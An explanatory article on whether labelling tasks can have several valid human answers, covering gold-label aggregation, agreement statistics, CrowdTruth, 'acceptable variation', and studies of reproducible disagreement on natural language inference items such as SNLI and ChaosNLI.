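# Pluralistic ground truth: can a labelling task have a range of valid human judgments?

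## What is a ground-truth label, and why is there usually only one?

In machine learning, a ground-truth label is the answer that researchers treat as correct for one item of data, such as a photograph, a sound clip or a pair of sentences. Researchers usually ask several people, called annotators, to label each item, and where the annotators disagree, the standard practice is to reduce their answers to a single gold label. Some researchers now argue that this can be a mistake, because certain items have a range of acceptable answers and a single label misrepresents them, however carefully it is chosen.

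Five annotators read a description of a person at sunrise "gliding with a huge parachute attached to them" and judged whether a second sentence follows from it: "The person is falling to safety with the parachute." Three said it does and two said the description leaves the matter open, so "follows" became the gold label. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, later gave the same pair to a hundred new annotators for a dataset named ChaosNLI, and fifty chose each answer. Both answers are defensible. Anyone under an open parachute is coming down, and the parachute is there to make the descent safe. But "falling to safety" suggests an escape from danger, and the description would also fit someone paragliding for fun.

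### How researchers make a gold label

In supervised learning, a program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs match the labels on a large set of training examples. Researchers then test the resulting model on new labelled examples and score it by how often it gives the gold label. Plank (2022) points out in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* that a decision to keep one label per item affects the whole process, from the data to the model to the evaluation. A model that answered "left open" for the parachute pair would lose a point, although half of a hundred people gave that answer.

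The most common way to reduce several answers to a single label is a majority vote. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or checking. Where annotators' answers needed reconciling, the papers mostly reported a majority vote. They reported probabilistic aggregation for only three datasets. In this method, a statistical model infers the most likely label, typically by estimating how reliable each annotator is. If annotators mark a point on a scale instead of picking a category, researchers often take the average. In expert adjudication, a specialist decides the labels for disputed items.

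Researchers can also discard disputed items. Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2005), in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment*, described a dataset in which two people judged every pair of texts. They discarded the 20% of pairs on which the judges differed, and one organiser then removed about another 13% that looked controversial. The remaining pairs became the gold standard. Outside teams who relabelled parts of it agreed with the gold labels 91% to 96% of the time. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because the organisers had already removed the pairs most likely to divide people.

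All these procedures rest on one assumption, which Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write as a formula. Simplified, it is:

label = true value of the item + error

The formula comes from survey research. Someone asked twice how many hours of television they watched per day last week may say two hours and then four when the truth is three. In a survey, each respondent has their own true value. The labelling version attaches the true value to the item, so every annotator who looks at the parachute pair is trying to report the same hidden answer, and any difference between their reports counts as error. The error need not be random. Chew and colleagues divide it into parts due to the item's difficulty, the annotator's steady habits and passing lapses such as fatigue. For tasks such as spotting hate speech, they also offer a version of the model in which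 the true label may differ between annotators.

Voting works well if the assumption holds. Suppose an item has two possible labels and each annotator independently finds the true one 80% of the time. A majority of five will then be right about 94% of the time, and adding annotators raises that figure. Now suppose the population splits evenly, as it seems to on the parachute pair. Either label is then equally likely to win a vote of five. About one time in sixteen, all five annotators will agree and the item will look clear. Adding annotators does not help, because the population has no majority label.

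The assumption that each item has one right answer also shapes how researchers collect labels. For a large dataset of sentence pairs, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, labelled one percent of the validation items themselves and offered annotators a one-dollar bonus for each matching label. The bonus encourages care, but it also pays annotators to guess what the researchers think, which is harmful only when an item has more than one right answer.

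Many questions plainly have a single correct answer. Plank's examples include whether an image contains a bird and what the capital of Italy is. Plank doubts that there is a single correct answer to questions such as whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no when someone asks if everything is OK.

### The inference task and its two definitions

Much of the evidence about disagreement comes from the task behind the parachute item, natural language inference (NLI). An annotator reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, from about 570,000 such pairs, the parachute pair among them. Their instructions used the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and gave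 an example for each label:

| Label | Hypothesis | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | The premise makes it definitely true. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | It might be true; the premise leaves it open. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | The dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. |

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world in which the premise is true. This definition is exact and does not depend on what annotators think, but it fits ordinary reading badly. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, consider the step from "There are Algerians in Paris" to "There are Algerians in France". Any search engine should make this inference, but it fails the logical definition because Paris could have belonged to another country. The definition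 also allows too many inferences. A self-contradictory premise is true in no possible world, so it entails every sentence, including unrelated ones.

The working definition in NLI comes from Dagan and his co-organisers. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) quotes their wording. A premise p entails a hypothesis h when "typically, a human reading p would infer" that h is very probably true. The definition assumes an ordinary command of the language and common background knowledge, and it does not require certainty. In one item from the 2005 dataset, the premise described a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers marked it true, while granting that in theory the cardinal could have survived into 1994. Researchers disagreed in 2005 and 2006 about how strictly to draw the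 task's boundaries, but the large datasets that followed mostly kept instructions light and relied on readers' ordinary judgment.

This definition makes the correct answer depend on facts about people. Korman and colleagues give the example of "Phil Rudd is from Tauranga" and "Phil Rudd is from New Zealand". New Zealanders typically draw the inference because they know that Tauranga is one of their cities, but most other people don't because they have never heard of it. Korman and colleagues conclude that whether one text entails another depends on the group of readers. They also replace what a reader *would* infer with what a reader would be *justified* in inferring, because people fail to draw many sound inferences when the hypothesis never occurs to them. For example, someone who reads that Charles is enjoying a relaxing bath will rarely infer that Charles has no morbid fear of bathing.

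The word "typically" is also a problem, because the definition doesn't say what share of readers must draw an inference for it to be typical. Half the readers draw the inference for the parachute pair. A strict reader of the definition would say that half is too few, so the correct label is neutral, but the three-to-two vote had made the gold label entailment. More generally, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski say that majority votes and averages suit the task only if people tend to resolve uncertainty by the same process.

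Bowman and colleagues saw a version of this problem before they collected any labels. Suppose the premise is that a boat sank in the Pacific and the hypothesis is that one sank in the Atlantic. Readers who assume that both sentences report the same sinking will call the pair a contradiction, while other readers can reasonably call it neutral. To give every pair "a single correct label", a designer has to apply one assumption throughout, and either choice has odd results. If both sentences are always taken to describe the same event, then "I had a sandwich for lunch today" contradicts "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court". If they are not, almost no sentences contradict each other. Bowman and colleagues therefore presented every premise as a photo caption and asked for hypotheses about the same photo, which settles most questions about who and what the sentences refer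 to.

Bowman and colleagues checked a tenth of the corpus with five annotators per pair. At least three annotators agreed on 98% of these pairs, enough for a gold label, and all five agreed on 58%. The 2% without three matching votes got a dash instead of a label, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of training and testing. Pairs with a three-to-two vote entered the dataset with the same standing as unanimous ones.

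### Measuring agreement and spread

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It can badly mislead. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a task of finding the places where a scientific text renames a gene, about 200 words in 19,000. Two annotators who marked entirely different sets of 200 words would still agree on about 98% of the text. Chance-corrected coefficients remove this illusion. The best known is kappa:

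κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and Pₑ is the share expected if the annotators assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two gene annotators would score just below zero. In the 2005 entailment data, the judges agreed on about 80% of pairs. True and false were about equally common, so random answers would match about half the time, and kappa is about (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

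Krippendorff's alpha follows the same logic but is based on disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Its practical advantages, according to *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, include that it can be calculated when annotators have skipped some items, and that it can treat a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2.

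Computational linguists commonly treat labels as reliable when kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, is above 0.8, and accept somewhat lower values in certain circumstances. SNLI's overall score was 0.70 on a version of kappa for many annotators, with 0.77 for contradiction and 0.60 for neutral. Bowman and colleagues still judged the rate of agreement extremely high, and attributed some of the remaining disagreement to "the uncertainty inherent in naturalistic NLI".

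Neither coefficient measures correctness. Artstein treats agreement as evidence that a labelling process is reproducible, and reproducibility as necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. James adds that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, while low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material. A coefficient for a whole dataset can also hide large differences within it. In a study that Artstein reports, four annotators rated how coherent a computer character's replies were. Alpha was 0.79 overall, but 0.10 on the half of the replies that were deliberately off-topic.

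To describe a single item, researchers use its label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label, and measure how evenly it spreads with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Each pᵢ is the share for one label. When everyone agrees, entropy is zero. The parachute pair, with half its labels on entailment and half on neutral, has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even three-way split would have about 1.58. In another pair from Nie and colleagues' data, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis says that she is listening to music. Both pairs began with a three-to-two vote for entailment, which gives each an entropy of 0.97 bits. But 93 of the hundred later annotators chose neutral for the headphones pair, which lowers its entropy to 0.37 bits, and its old gold label now seems to have been an accident of who was asked.

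Comparing two distributions takes another tool, the Jensen-Shannon distance. Call the distributions p and q, and let m be their average, label by label. The distance is:

JSD(p, q) = √( ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) )

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, reaches 1 when they have no label in common. For the parachute pair, the five original votes (60% entailment, 40% neutral) are about 0.09 from the hundred later ones, while the gold label, which puts everything on entailment, is about 0.56 from them. The original votes already showed the split fairly accurately, but the majority vote reduced them to a single label.

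### Three separate claims

People who argue about gold labels often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that people disagree about an item, that their disagreement is reproducible, and that more than one answer to the item is valid.

Five votes are enough to show that people disagree, but the cause may be trivial, such as a slip of the mouse or a tired annotator. In that case, the usual remedy of collecting more votes and taking the majority is the right one. To show that a disagreement is reproducible, researchers have to ask a new group of annotators and see whether it divides in about the same way. They can use a distance between distributions to measure how closely the two groups match. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski framed their study around whether disagreement is noise or a reproducible signal.

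A reproducible split can still contain a mistake. Korman and colleagues mention a reader who believes that Paris is in Italy and so does not infer that Algerians in Paris are in France. If a third of the population shared that belief, every new sample of annotators would split two to one, and the minority would be wrong each time. Annotators can also agree on one label when another is valid. All five might label the example of the two sinking boats a contradiction, but neutral would still be a reasonable answer for anyone who did not assume a single boat.

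Plank's term "human label variation" concerns validity. It covers plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. How far reproducibility supports validity depends on how the task is defined. If the right label is whatever readers typically infer, a reproducible split among competent readers is strong evidence that no single label is right. If it is what readers would be justified in inferring, half of them can make the same mistake, and defending their answer requires showing that the sentences support it.

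## What does it mean for an item to have a range of acceptable labels?

Aroyo and Welty (2013), in *Harnessing Disagreement in Crowdsourcing a Relation Extraction Gold Standard*, made an early case for accepting several labels on one item. They needed examples from medical text for relation extraction, in which a program identifies how two terms in a sentence are related, for instance that a drug treats a disease. An earlier version of the task, for experts, covered five relations and took eight months and ten pages of instructions to set up before agreement (kappa) passed 0.60. Aroyo and Welty came to think that such instructions often raise agreement by ruling out reasonable answers. They cite an older set of guidelines under which a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming "here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counts as locating her in the capital, although on one clear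 reading she is somewhere else.

### Crowd truth

Aroyo and Welty gave brief instructions to non-experts hired through an online platform, who could tick any of twelve relations for each sentence, or "other" or "none". They treated disagreement as information about the sentence, the set of labels and the annotator. When annotators who usually agree split over a sentence, the sentence is probably vague or ambiguous. When annotators confuse the same relations across many sentences, the relations probably overlap. An annotator who disagrees with nearly everyone on nearly everything is probably careless.

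*Crowd Truth*, the published version of the paper, called the pooled judgments a new type of ground truth. Aroyo and Welty (2015) gave the philosophy behind this in *Truth Is a Lie*, arguing that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement and consensus. On this view, the crowd's pooled judgments replace an expert's single answer instead of serving as a cheap estimate of it. The habit that Aroyo and Welty opposed has lasted, and Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) call it a "consensus trap" in their review of annotation research from 2020 to 2025.

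One of the 2013 sentences describes methylergometrine, a drug "most commonly used to prevent or control excessive bleeding". Asked how the drug relates to the bleeding, eight annotators ticked "treats", five "prevents", two "causes", two "location", one "diagnoses" and one "symptom". The crowd-truth score of a relation r is:

score(r) = vᵣ / √(Σ vᵢ²)

Here vᵣ is the number of people who ticked r, and the sum runs over all the options. For this sentence the denominator is √(64 + 25 + 4 + 4 + 1 + 1), or about 9.95, so "treats" scores 0.80, "prevents" 0.50, "causes" and "location" 0.20 each, and the last two 0.10 each. The score is the cosine of the angle between the vector of actual votes and one in which everyone ticked only r. Aroyo and Welty treat it as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation, but it does not behave like one, because the scores here add up to 1.9, and an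 even split between two labels, like the one on the parachute pair, gives each of them 0.71. A sentence's highest score measures its clarity, and researchers give clearer sentences more weight when they train and test a program.

The method scores annotators in a similar way. For each sentence, it compares one annotator's ticks with the combined ticks of everybody else, again using cosine similarity, and averages the results. It also averages the annotator's agreement with each other individual, which can reveal a like-minded minority. Aroyo and Welty discard only annotators who consistently disagree with the crowd and do not generally agree with any other individual. They exclude the least clear sentences from the calculation so that being assigned harder sentences doesn't lower an annotator's score.

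These measures are circular, since an unclear sentence makes good annotators look bad and bad annotators make a clear sentence look unclear. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) deals with this by giving every sentence, annotator and label a quality score of 1, then repeatedly recalculating each score, weighted by the others, until the scores stop changing. The final score for a label is the share of annotators who chose it, with better annotators counting for more. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (McCluskey, Enshaei and Hasan, 2021) describes a case in which nineteen annotators choose one label and one chooses another. Because the item looks clear, the dissenter's quality score falls sharply. If annotators spread evenly over ten labels, the item's score falls most. The calculation uses only the pattern of votes, so it treats a lone dissenter the same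 whether their answer is a mistake or a good one that nobody else thought of.

### How well the crowd's votes track reasonable answers

Aroyo and Welty also asked two experts to judge whether the relations that people ticked were reasonable readings of the sentences. For the methylergometrine sentence, the judges accepted "treats" and "prevents" and rejected the other four ticked relations. They also thought that the general relation "associated with" applied, though nobody had ticked it. Counting both ticked and unticked relations, the crowd was right 81% of the time on average, while two expert annotators who had done the same task were right 79% of the time. The crowd's lead comes entirely from "associated with", on which it scored 87% and the annotators 31%. On the other eleven relations, the annotators were ahead by about 84% to 80%.

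The judges also found that the most popular relation was the best reading for only 74% of sentences. Twelve of fifteen annotators ticked "causes" for a sentence with the words "pneumonia" and "streptococcus" highlighted. The sentence does say that a streptococcus causes pneumonia, but it uses the word "pneumonia" twice, and the highlighted one is in a clause about a different bacterium. The judges marked the popular answer wrong, although Aroyo and Welty thought it arguably reasonable. This is hard to square with the idea that truth is a matter of consensus, because if the crowd's pooled judgments are the truth, two judges have no grounds for overruling twelve of fifteen annotators.

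Later tests of the method also needed an outside judge. In *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017) collected about fifteen crowd judgments for each of 975 sentences and compared them with the judgments of medical students, one student per sentence. They then trained a program on each set of labels and scored it by F1, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. For "causes", the program scored 0.642 when trained on crowd labels and 0.638 when trained on students' labels. For "treats", the scores were 0.854 and 0.832, a difference that was not statistically significant. The crowd labels cost a third less, so matching the students was a useful result. But where crowd and student disagreed, the research team decided who was right, and it dropped 47 cases that it could not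 decide. Dumitrache and her co-authors acknowledged that this put a method designed for ambiguous sentences at a disadvantage. It also means that the test provides little evidence about the sentences for which a range of answers is most plausible.

*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) made a broader comparison of crowd-truth scores and majority voting, across four tasks: medical relations, events in tweets, events in news sentences, and descriptions of sounds. Crowd truth had the higher F1 score on all four, by 0.91 to 0.85 on medical relations and by 0.96 to 0.54 on news events. Part of the advantage comes from the set-up. The researchers converted crowd-truth scores to yes or no using the cut-off that gave the best result on each task, from 0.6 for medical relations down to 0.05 for news events, while majority voting generally had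 to use one half. One of the researchers also settled the cases on which crowd and experts differed. When the team used the experts' own labels as the standard, majority voting did about as well as crowd truth on medical relations. The large gains came on tasks where people could give as many answers as they liked, and where requiring a majority discards most of the good ones.

McCluskey and his co-authors independently tested crowd truth with simulated annotators. It recovered the correct labels significantly better than majority voting in 55 of 420 settings with less accurate annotators, and in 3 of 70 with more accurate ones. Every simulated item had one true label, an assumption that Aroyo and Welty reject. The results suggest that crowd truth is seldom worth the trouble for questions with a single answer, but they don't show how well it works on other questions.

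### Acceptable variation

Palomaki, Rhinehart and Tseng (2018), three researchers at Google, take a middle position in *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations*. They agree that many items have no single right label, but they do not trust the crowd in all cases. Some items have only one acceptable answer, and some answers are simply bad. They use the term "acceptable variation" to cover every label for an item that is good enough by the task's own standard of quality. Following earlier work on crowdsourcing, they define quality as how far a result meets the requirements of the person who commissioned the labels, regardless of how many annotators chose it.

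Palomaki and colleagues take their main examples from Aroyo and Welty's medical data. One sentence reports that riboflavin deficiency may occur in adolescents and "may be related to dietary intake of riboflavin". Fifteen people gave sixteen judgments on how riboflavin relates to riboflavin deficiency. Another sentence reports that several fungi may cause fungal infections. The table shows the votes, their scores under the crowd-truth formula, and any verdicts Palomaki and colleagues gave.

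| Item | Relation | Votes | Crowd-truth score | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riboflavin | associated with | 4 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Riboflavin | causes | 3 | 0.47 | Perhaps not |
| Riboflavin | symptom | 3 | 0.47 | Perhaps not |
| Riboflavin | prevents | 1 | 0.16 | Yes, on one reading |
| Riboflavin | side effect | 1 | 0.16 | Perhaps not |
| Riboflavin | manifestation | 1 | 0.16 | Unlikely |
| Riboflavin | part of; diagnoses; other | 1 each | 0.16 each | No verdict |
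| Fungi | causes | 13 | 0.99 | Yes |
| Fungi | part of | 2 | 0.15 | No verdict |
| Fungi | associated with | 1 | 0.08 | Yes |

The riboflavin sentence does not specify whether the intake is too low, adequate or too high. If "dietary intake" means the recommended amount, then riboflavin prevents the deficiency, and the one person who ticked "prevents" gave an acceptable answer. The three people who ticked "causes" probably had too little riboflavin in mind. The sentence suggests a causal link, but a lack of riboflavin causes the deficiency, and the task asked about riboflavin itself. Palomaki and her colleagues therefore say that "causes" may fall outside the range, although more people chose it. They still value such answers as evidence of how the sentence misleads readers.

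For the fungi, "causes" is the obvious answer because the sentence contains the word "caused". But anything that causes an infection is also associated with it, so the single vote for the broader relation is acceptable too. Palomaki and colleagues infer that an item can have more than one acceptable label even with 90% agreement.

If these verdicts are right, no cut-off on the crowd-truth score can separate the acceptable labels from the rest. A cut-off of 0.5 would exclude both acceptable lone votes. A cut-off of 0.08, low enough to admit "associated with" for the fungi, would also admit every label anyone gave for riboflavin, including "manifestation".

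In the riboflavin example, "prevents" and "causes" depend on conflicting ideas about how much riboflavin people ate, so a reader has to settle on one. In the fungi example, "causes" and "associated with" are both true, and annotators could tick both. The fungi example shows that a majority can leave out a correct label, but not that two incompatible labels can both be acceptable. Anyone defending both answers to the parachute pair needs that second claim, because an annotator in that task must choose between "follows" and "left open".

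The verdict on "associated with" can also be challenged. The annotators' instructions defined the relation as holding between "signs, symptoms, or findings that often appear together", with smokers and yellow teeth as the example. A fungus is not obviously a sign, a symptom or a finding. Aroyo and Welty's judges, like Palomaki and her colleagues, read the relation more broadly, as one that overlaps with most of the others. An annotator who kept to the written definition could reasonably have not selected "associated with".

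In a third example, from a collection of sound clips, ten people described a recording of a hand-held electric beater in their own keywords. Six wrote "drill" or "drilling", two wrote "blender" and two wrote "machine". One of the six also wrote "mixer". Palomaki and colleagues place "machine" within the acceptable range, as the choice of cautious listeners. "Drill" is false, although a majority chose it. Palomaki and colleagues note that it could still be useful as a record of what many people hear in the clip, but they do not say outright whether it is acceptable.

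### Advice for designing a task

Palomaki and colleagues recommend that designers run an open-ended pilot before fixing the list of labels, then add any unexpected answers that are acceptable. A designer who knows where the data came from and what the model is for may not think of answers that occur readily to an outsider. Tseng had earlier helped to do something similar for compound nouns. Annotators first explained in their own words how the two nouns in each compound were related, and the designers then chose a more consistent format for the explanations and expanded the guidelines and training. Designers who do not want a fully open task could at least add a comment box where annotators can report a missing option.

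Palomaki and colleagues also propose checking annotators with "golden questions" instead of "golden answers". Designers commonly include items with golden answers, which experts have labelled in advance, and mark down anyone who gives a different label. This penalises people for acceptable answers, particularly when the designers have picked tricky items to make the most of scarce expert time. Golden questions are prompts on which careful people should all give the same answer, and they need not relate to the main task. Someone who answers them consistently is probably paying attention, so their unusual answers to the main items should be taken seriously.

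The proposal is sensible, but Palomaki and colleagues did not test it. Their closest evidence is Aroyo and Welty's earlier work, which used three signs of poor work to pick out 12 of 110 annotators, with a reported accuracy of 98%. The signs were constant disagreement with others, justifications copied from the sentence, and an unusually high number of relations ticked per sentence. Checks like these assess annotators, not whether a particular answer is acceptable. The twelve annotators who misread the pneumonia sentence might have passed many golden questions. Palomaki and colleagues say that designers would still have to separate acceptable variation from variation caused by a badly written question.

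### Is the range discovered or stipulated?

A requester who sets the standard has some control over how wide the range of acceptable labels is. If they want to know what made the sound in each clip, they should reject "drill" for the electric beater, but if they want to know what each clip sounds like, they should accept it. In the four-task comparison, whose sound clips came from the same online library, Dumitrache and her co-authors removed careless annotators and counted every remaining label as correct. They accepted both "balloon popping" and "gunshot" for the same sound.

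The same applies to the lone "prevents" for riboflavin. Palomaki and colleagues suggest that the person who chose it may already have known how riboflavin relates to the deficiency. In the 2017 medical study, Dumitrache and colleagues treated such background knowledge as a source of error. Their medical students chose "causes" for a sentence that mentions only "the relation between" haemophilia and a joint disease, because they knew that one causes the other. A requester who wants only what the text states has the same reason to reject "prevents".

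Once the standard is fixed, however, which labels meet it is a matter of fact. For example, "machine" correctly describes the beater and "drill" does not. A pilot study may also turn up good answers that the requester hadn't thought of. Demanding one label for an unclear sentence does not make the sentence clear. To get a single answer about riboflavin, the requester would have to add a rule about which level of intake to assume, much as Bowman and colleagues asked annotators to treat both sentences of a pair as captions for one photo. Some researchers think that designers should write more such rules, and that a range of answers only shows that the guidelines are unfinished.

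The standard also determines whether a label's acceptability is independent of votes, as Palomaki and colleagues say it is. Their examples concern what a sentence expresses or what a sound is, which the crowd can get wrong. They did not examine any NLI data. The usual working definition of NLI rests on what people typically infer, so an answer that almost nobody gives is wrong under that definition. A lone annotator could be right only under a standard of justified inference like that of Korman and colleagues.

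Requesters rarely state a standard precise enough to settle such cases, so somebody has to judge the labels. Palomaki and colleagues judged the labels for the medical sentences and the sound clips themselves, although other people had designed both tasks. They say they have also identified acceptable variation by hand in a relatively small part of their own datasets, and they leave an automatic method to future work. They do not report how many labels they judged or whether other judges would have accepted the same ones. The 47 medical cases that Dumitrache's team could not settle suggest that judges would sometimes disagree about which labels are acceptable.

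Judges may also have a reason to be generous about which labels they accept. Aroyo and Welty admitted in 2013 that their approach could look "self-promoting", because a program scores better when more of its answers count as correct. The same concern applies when people set the acceptable range for a test of their own program. Later researchers have tried to make the judging more systematic. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that the acceptable range may differ between subsets of items, and *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a procedure in which annotators explain their labels and then judge whether their own and each other's explanations make sense.

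## Does disagreement persist when more people are asked or more context is given?

If an item has a range of acceptable answers, people should keep giving different answers as researchers ask more of them. If the disagreement disappears when researchers ask more people or give annotators more context, that suggests the item had one answer and the first annotators were too few or too poorly informed to find it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested both possibilities on inference items.

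### Fifty judgments per pair

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets. Two were SNLI, the caption-based corpus that contains the parachute pair, and MNLI, which Williams and colleagues built the same way from letters, fiction, telephone conversations and other genres. The other three were an early set of news sentences with expert labels, a collection of common-sense inferences rated for likelihood, and a collection whose hypotheses come mostly from templates that target particular points of meaning. The researchers kept only pairs whose sentences were both 20 words or shorter, and balanced the sample across the original labels. They did not select pairs for disagreement.

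Fifty people rated each pair online, using a slider that ran from definitely false to definitely true. The centre meant that the premise did not settle whether the hypothesis was true. The slider recorded a number from −50 to 50, which the annotators did not see. They could also tick a box to report that a sentence made no sense. The brief instructions told people to use their best judgment. For a premise about a woman on a beach with her feet in the water, the examples placed "The woman is outside" at the far right, a hypothesis that she is in her living room at the far left, and one that she has brown hair in the centre.

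Pavlick and Kwiatkowski screened out unreliable work by correlating each annotator's ratings with those of every other annotator who had rated the same pairs. The average correlation was 0.48, and all the abnormal correlations came from 14 of the 509 annotators. They dropped these 14, another 37 who had too few usable ratings, and any pair left with fewer than 15 ratings. The remaining 496 pairs had an average of 39 ratings each. Putting the 37 annotators back did not change the overall findings.

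They also rescaled the ratings, because some people push a slider to its ends and others barely move it:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is a rating, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that annotator's ratings in a batch of 20 pairs. After rescaling, everyone's ratings have the same average and spread, and a score of zero roughly means "left open".

The test itself starts from an assumption about what noise looks like. If a pair has one true answer and annotators miss it by random amounts, their ratings should form a single bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on the true answer. A hard pair would produce a wider curve, but still only one. If annotators fall into groups that understand the pair differently, a mixture of several curves should fit better:

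p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂) + …

Each N is a bell curve with its own centre μ and spread σ, and its weight w is the share of ratings it accounts for. For every pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside 10 ratings at random and fitted both a single Gaussian and a mixture to the rest, about 29 on average. The fitting procedure chose how many curves the mixture needed, and could choose one. They then calculated how probable the 10 held-out ratings were under each model, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. They tested on held-out ratings because extra curves can always make a mixture fit the ratings it was fitted to more closely. If a second curve had captured only a chance cluster, the mixture would predict the held-out ratings worse than a single curve does.

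For most pairs, the mixture predicted ratings no better than a single Gaussian, and when Pavlick and Kwiatkowski forced a second curve onto these pairs, the predictions often got worse. They interpret this as consensus on one answer. For 20% of pairs, however, a second curve had a weight above 0.2, and when the mixtures used extra curves, they rarely predicted the unseen ratings worse than a single Gaussian did. Few pairs had three or more sizeable groups. Results were broadly similar across the five datasets, with the least variation in the expert-labelled news sentences. In one of the split pairs, annotators disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

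### What a second curve can mean

The 20% figure assumes that noise in the ratings is Gaussian, which is doubtful because the slider has ends. If every annotator thinks a hypothesis is true, three quarters of them might push the slider to its maximum of 50 while a more cautious quarter stop at 30. The best single Gaussian for these ratings has a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of about 8.7, so it puts more than a quarter of the ratings above 50, where there can't be any. A mixture with one narrow curve at 50 and another at 30 would predict new ratings far better, and its second curve would have a weight of 0.25. The pair would then count towards the 20% even though nobody disagrees about the label. When Pavlick and Kwiatkowski later converted ratings to labels to compare them with a model's, they counted everything above 16.7 as entailment, so 30 and 50 would get the same label.

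Rescaling corrects for consistently cautious annotators, but it can give identical ratings different values. If an annotator puts half of a batch at each end of the slider, their standard deviation is 50, so a rating of 50 becomes 1.0. If another uses the two ends and the centre equally, their standard deviation is about 41, and the same rating becomes 1.2.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski do not report how many of their split pairs have two peaks on different answers, but they show several with clearly separate peaks, which a bounded scale cannot easily explain. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the 20% figure than on the existence of split pairs.

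A newer slider study, *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026), found no evidence of second peaks. It used 210 pairs in which the premise makes the hypothesis more or less likely without settling it. For example, the premise is that a drought occurred in the region and the hypothesis is that the crops perished. Between 25 and 30 people rated each pair from 0 to 100, after practice examples with feedback and with a guide to what different parts of the scale meant. Kamath and colleagues did not rescale the ratings. They checked for multiple peaks with Silverman's test, which does not require a Gaussian shape, and it did not reject a single peak for any pair.

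This result is weaker than it looks. Even if all 210 pairs had one peak, a well-calibrated test at the 5% level would have raised about ten false alarms. This test raised none, which suggests that it is very cautious, and with fewer than 30 or so ratings per pair it could easily miss a small second group. The two sets of pairs also differ. Kamath and colleagues report that ratings in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's data cluster at the ends and centre of the slider, with hardly any between, while the newer pairs drew many intermediate ratings.

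Even when ratings have only one peak, the spread around it may be more than noise. When 30 new people rated 30 of the pairs, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original averages, and the distributions did not differ significantly. In another round, with a slightly different question, the correlation was 0.97. People never agreed that a pair was moderately likely, and their ratings were widely scattered whenever the typical rating fell near the middle of the scale. The Gaussian test can therefore also err in the other direction, by counting a pair as a case of consensus when people reliably give it a wide range of ratings.

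### A hundred labels per item

Nie and colleagues avoided the problems of a slider by keeping the usual labels. Their ChaosNLI dataset has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Of these items, 3,113 come from SNLI and MNLI, and the other 1,532 come from a related task called abductive inference, in which annotators read the beginning and end of a short story and choose which of two events better explains how the beginning led to the end.

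Nie and colleagues could not use agreement to catch careless annotators, because they expected careful people to disagree. Instead, they tested annotators on questions similar to the golden questions that Palomaki and colleagues had recommended. To find these, they collected 50 labels for each of a separate set of examples and kept the examples on which more than 95% of people agreed. New annotators had to label five of these without a mistake. They then practised on ten to twelve more, with corrections, and needed an accuracy of 75% to continue. During the main task, about one item in ten was another check, and anyone who fell below 75% on the checks or missed four in a row had to stop. For SNLI and MNLI, about 40% of applicants failed the entry test, and the later checks removed 14%.

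Annotators who stayed eventually matched the consensus on an average of about 92% of the clear examples. Since even well-screened annotators differ from the consensus on about one easy answer in twelve, a few minority votes out of a hundred may just be mistakes.

| | SNLI | MNLI | Abductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with 100 new labels | 1,514 | 1,599 | 1,532 |
| How Nie and colleagues chose them | Three of five original annotators agreed | Three of five original annotators agreed | Whole development set |
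| Original label overturned by new majority | 25% | 32% | 11% |
| Average distance between two panels of 100 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
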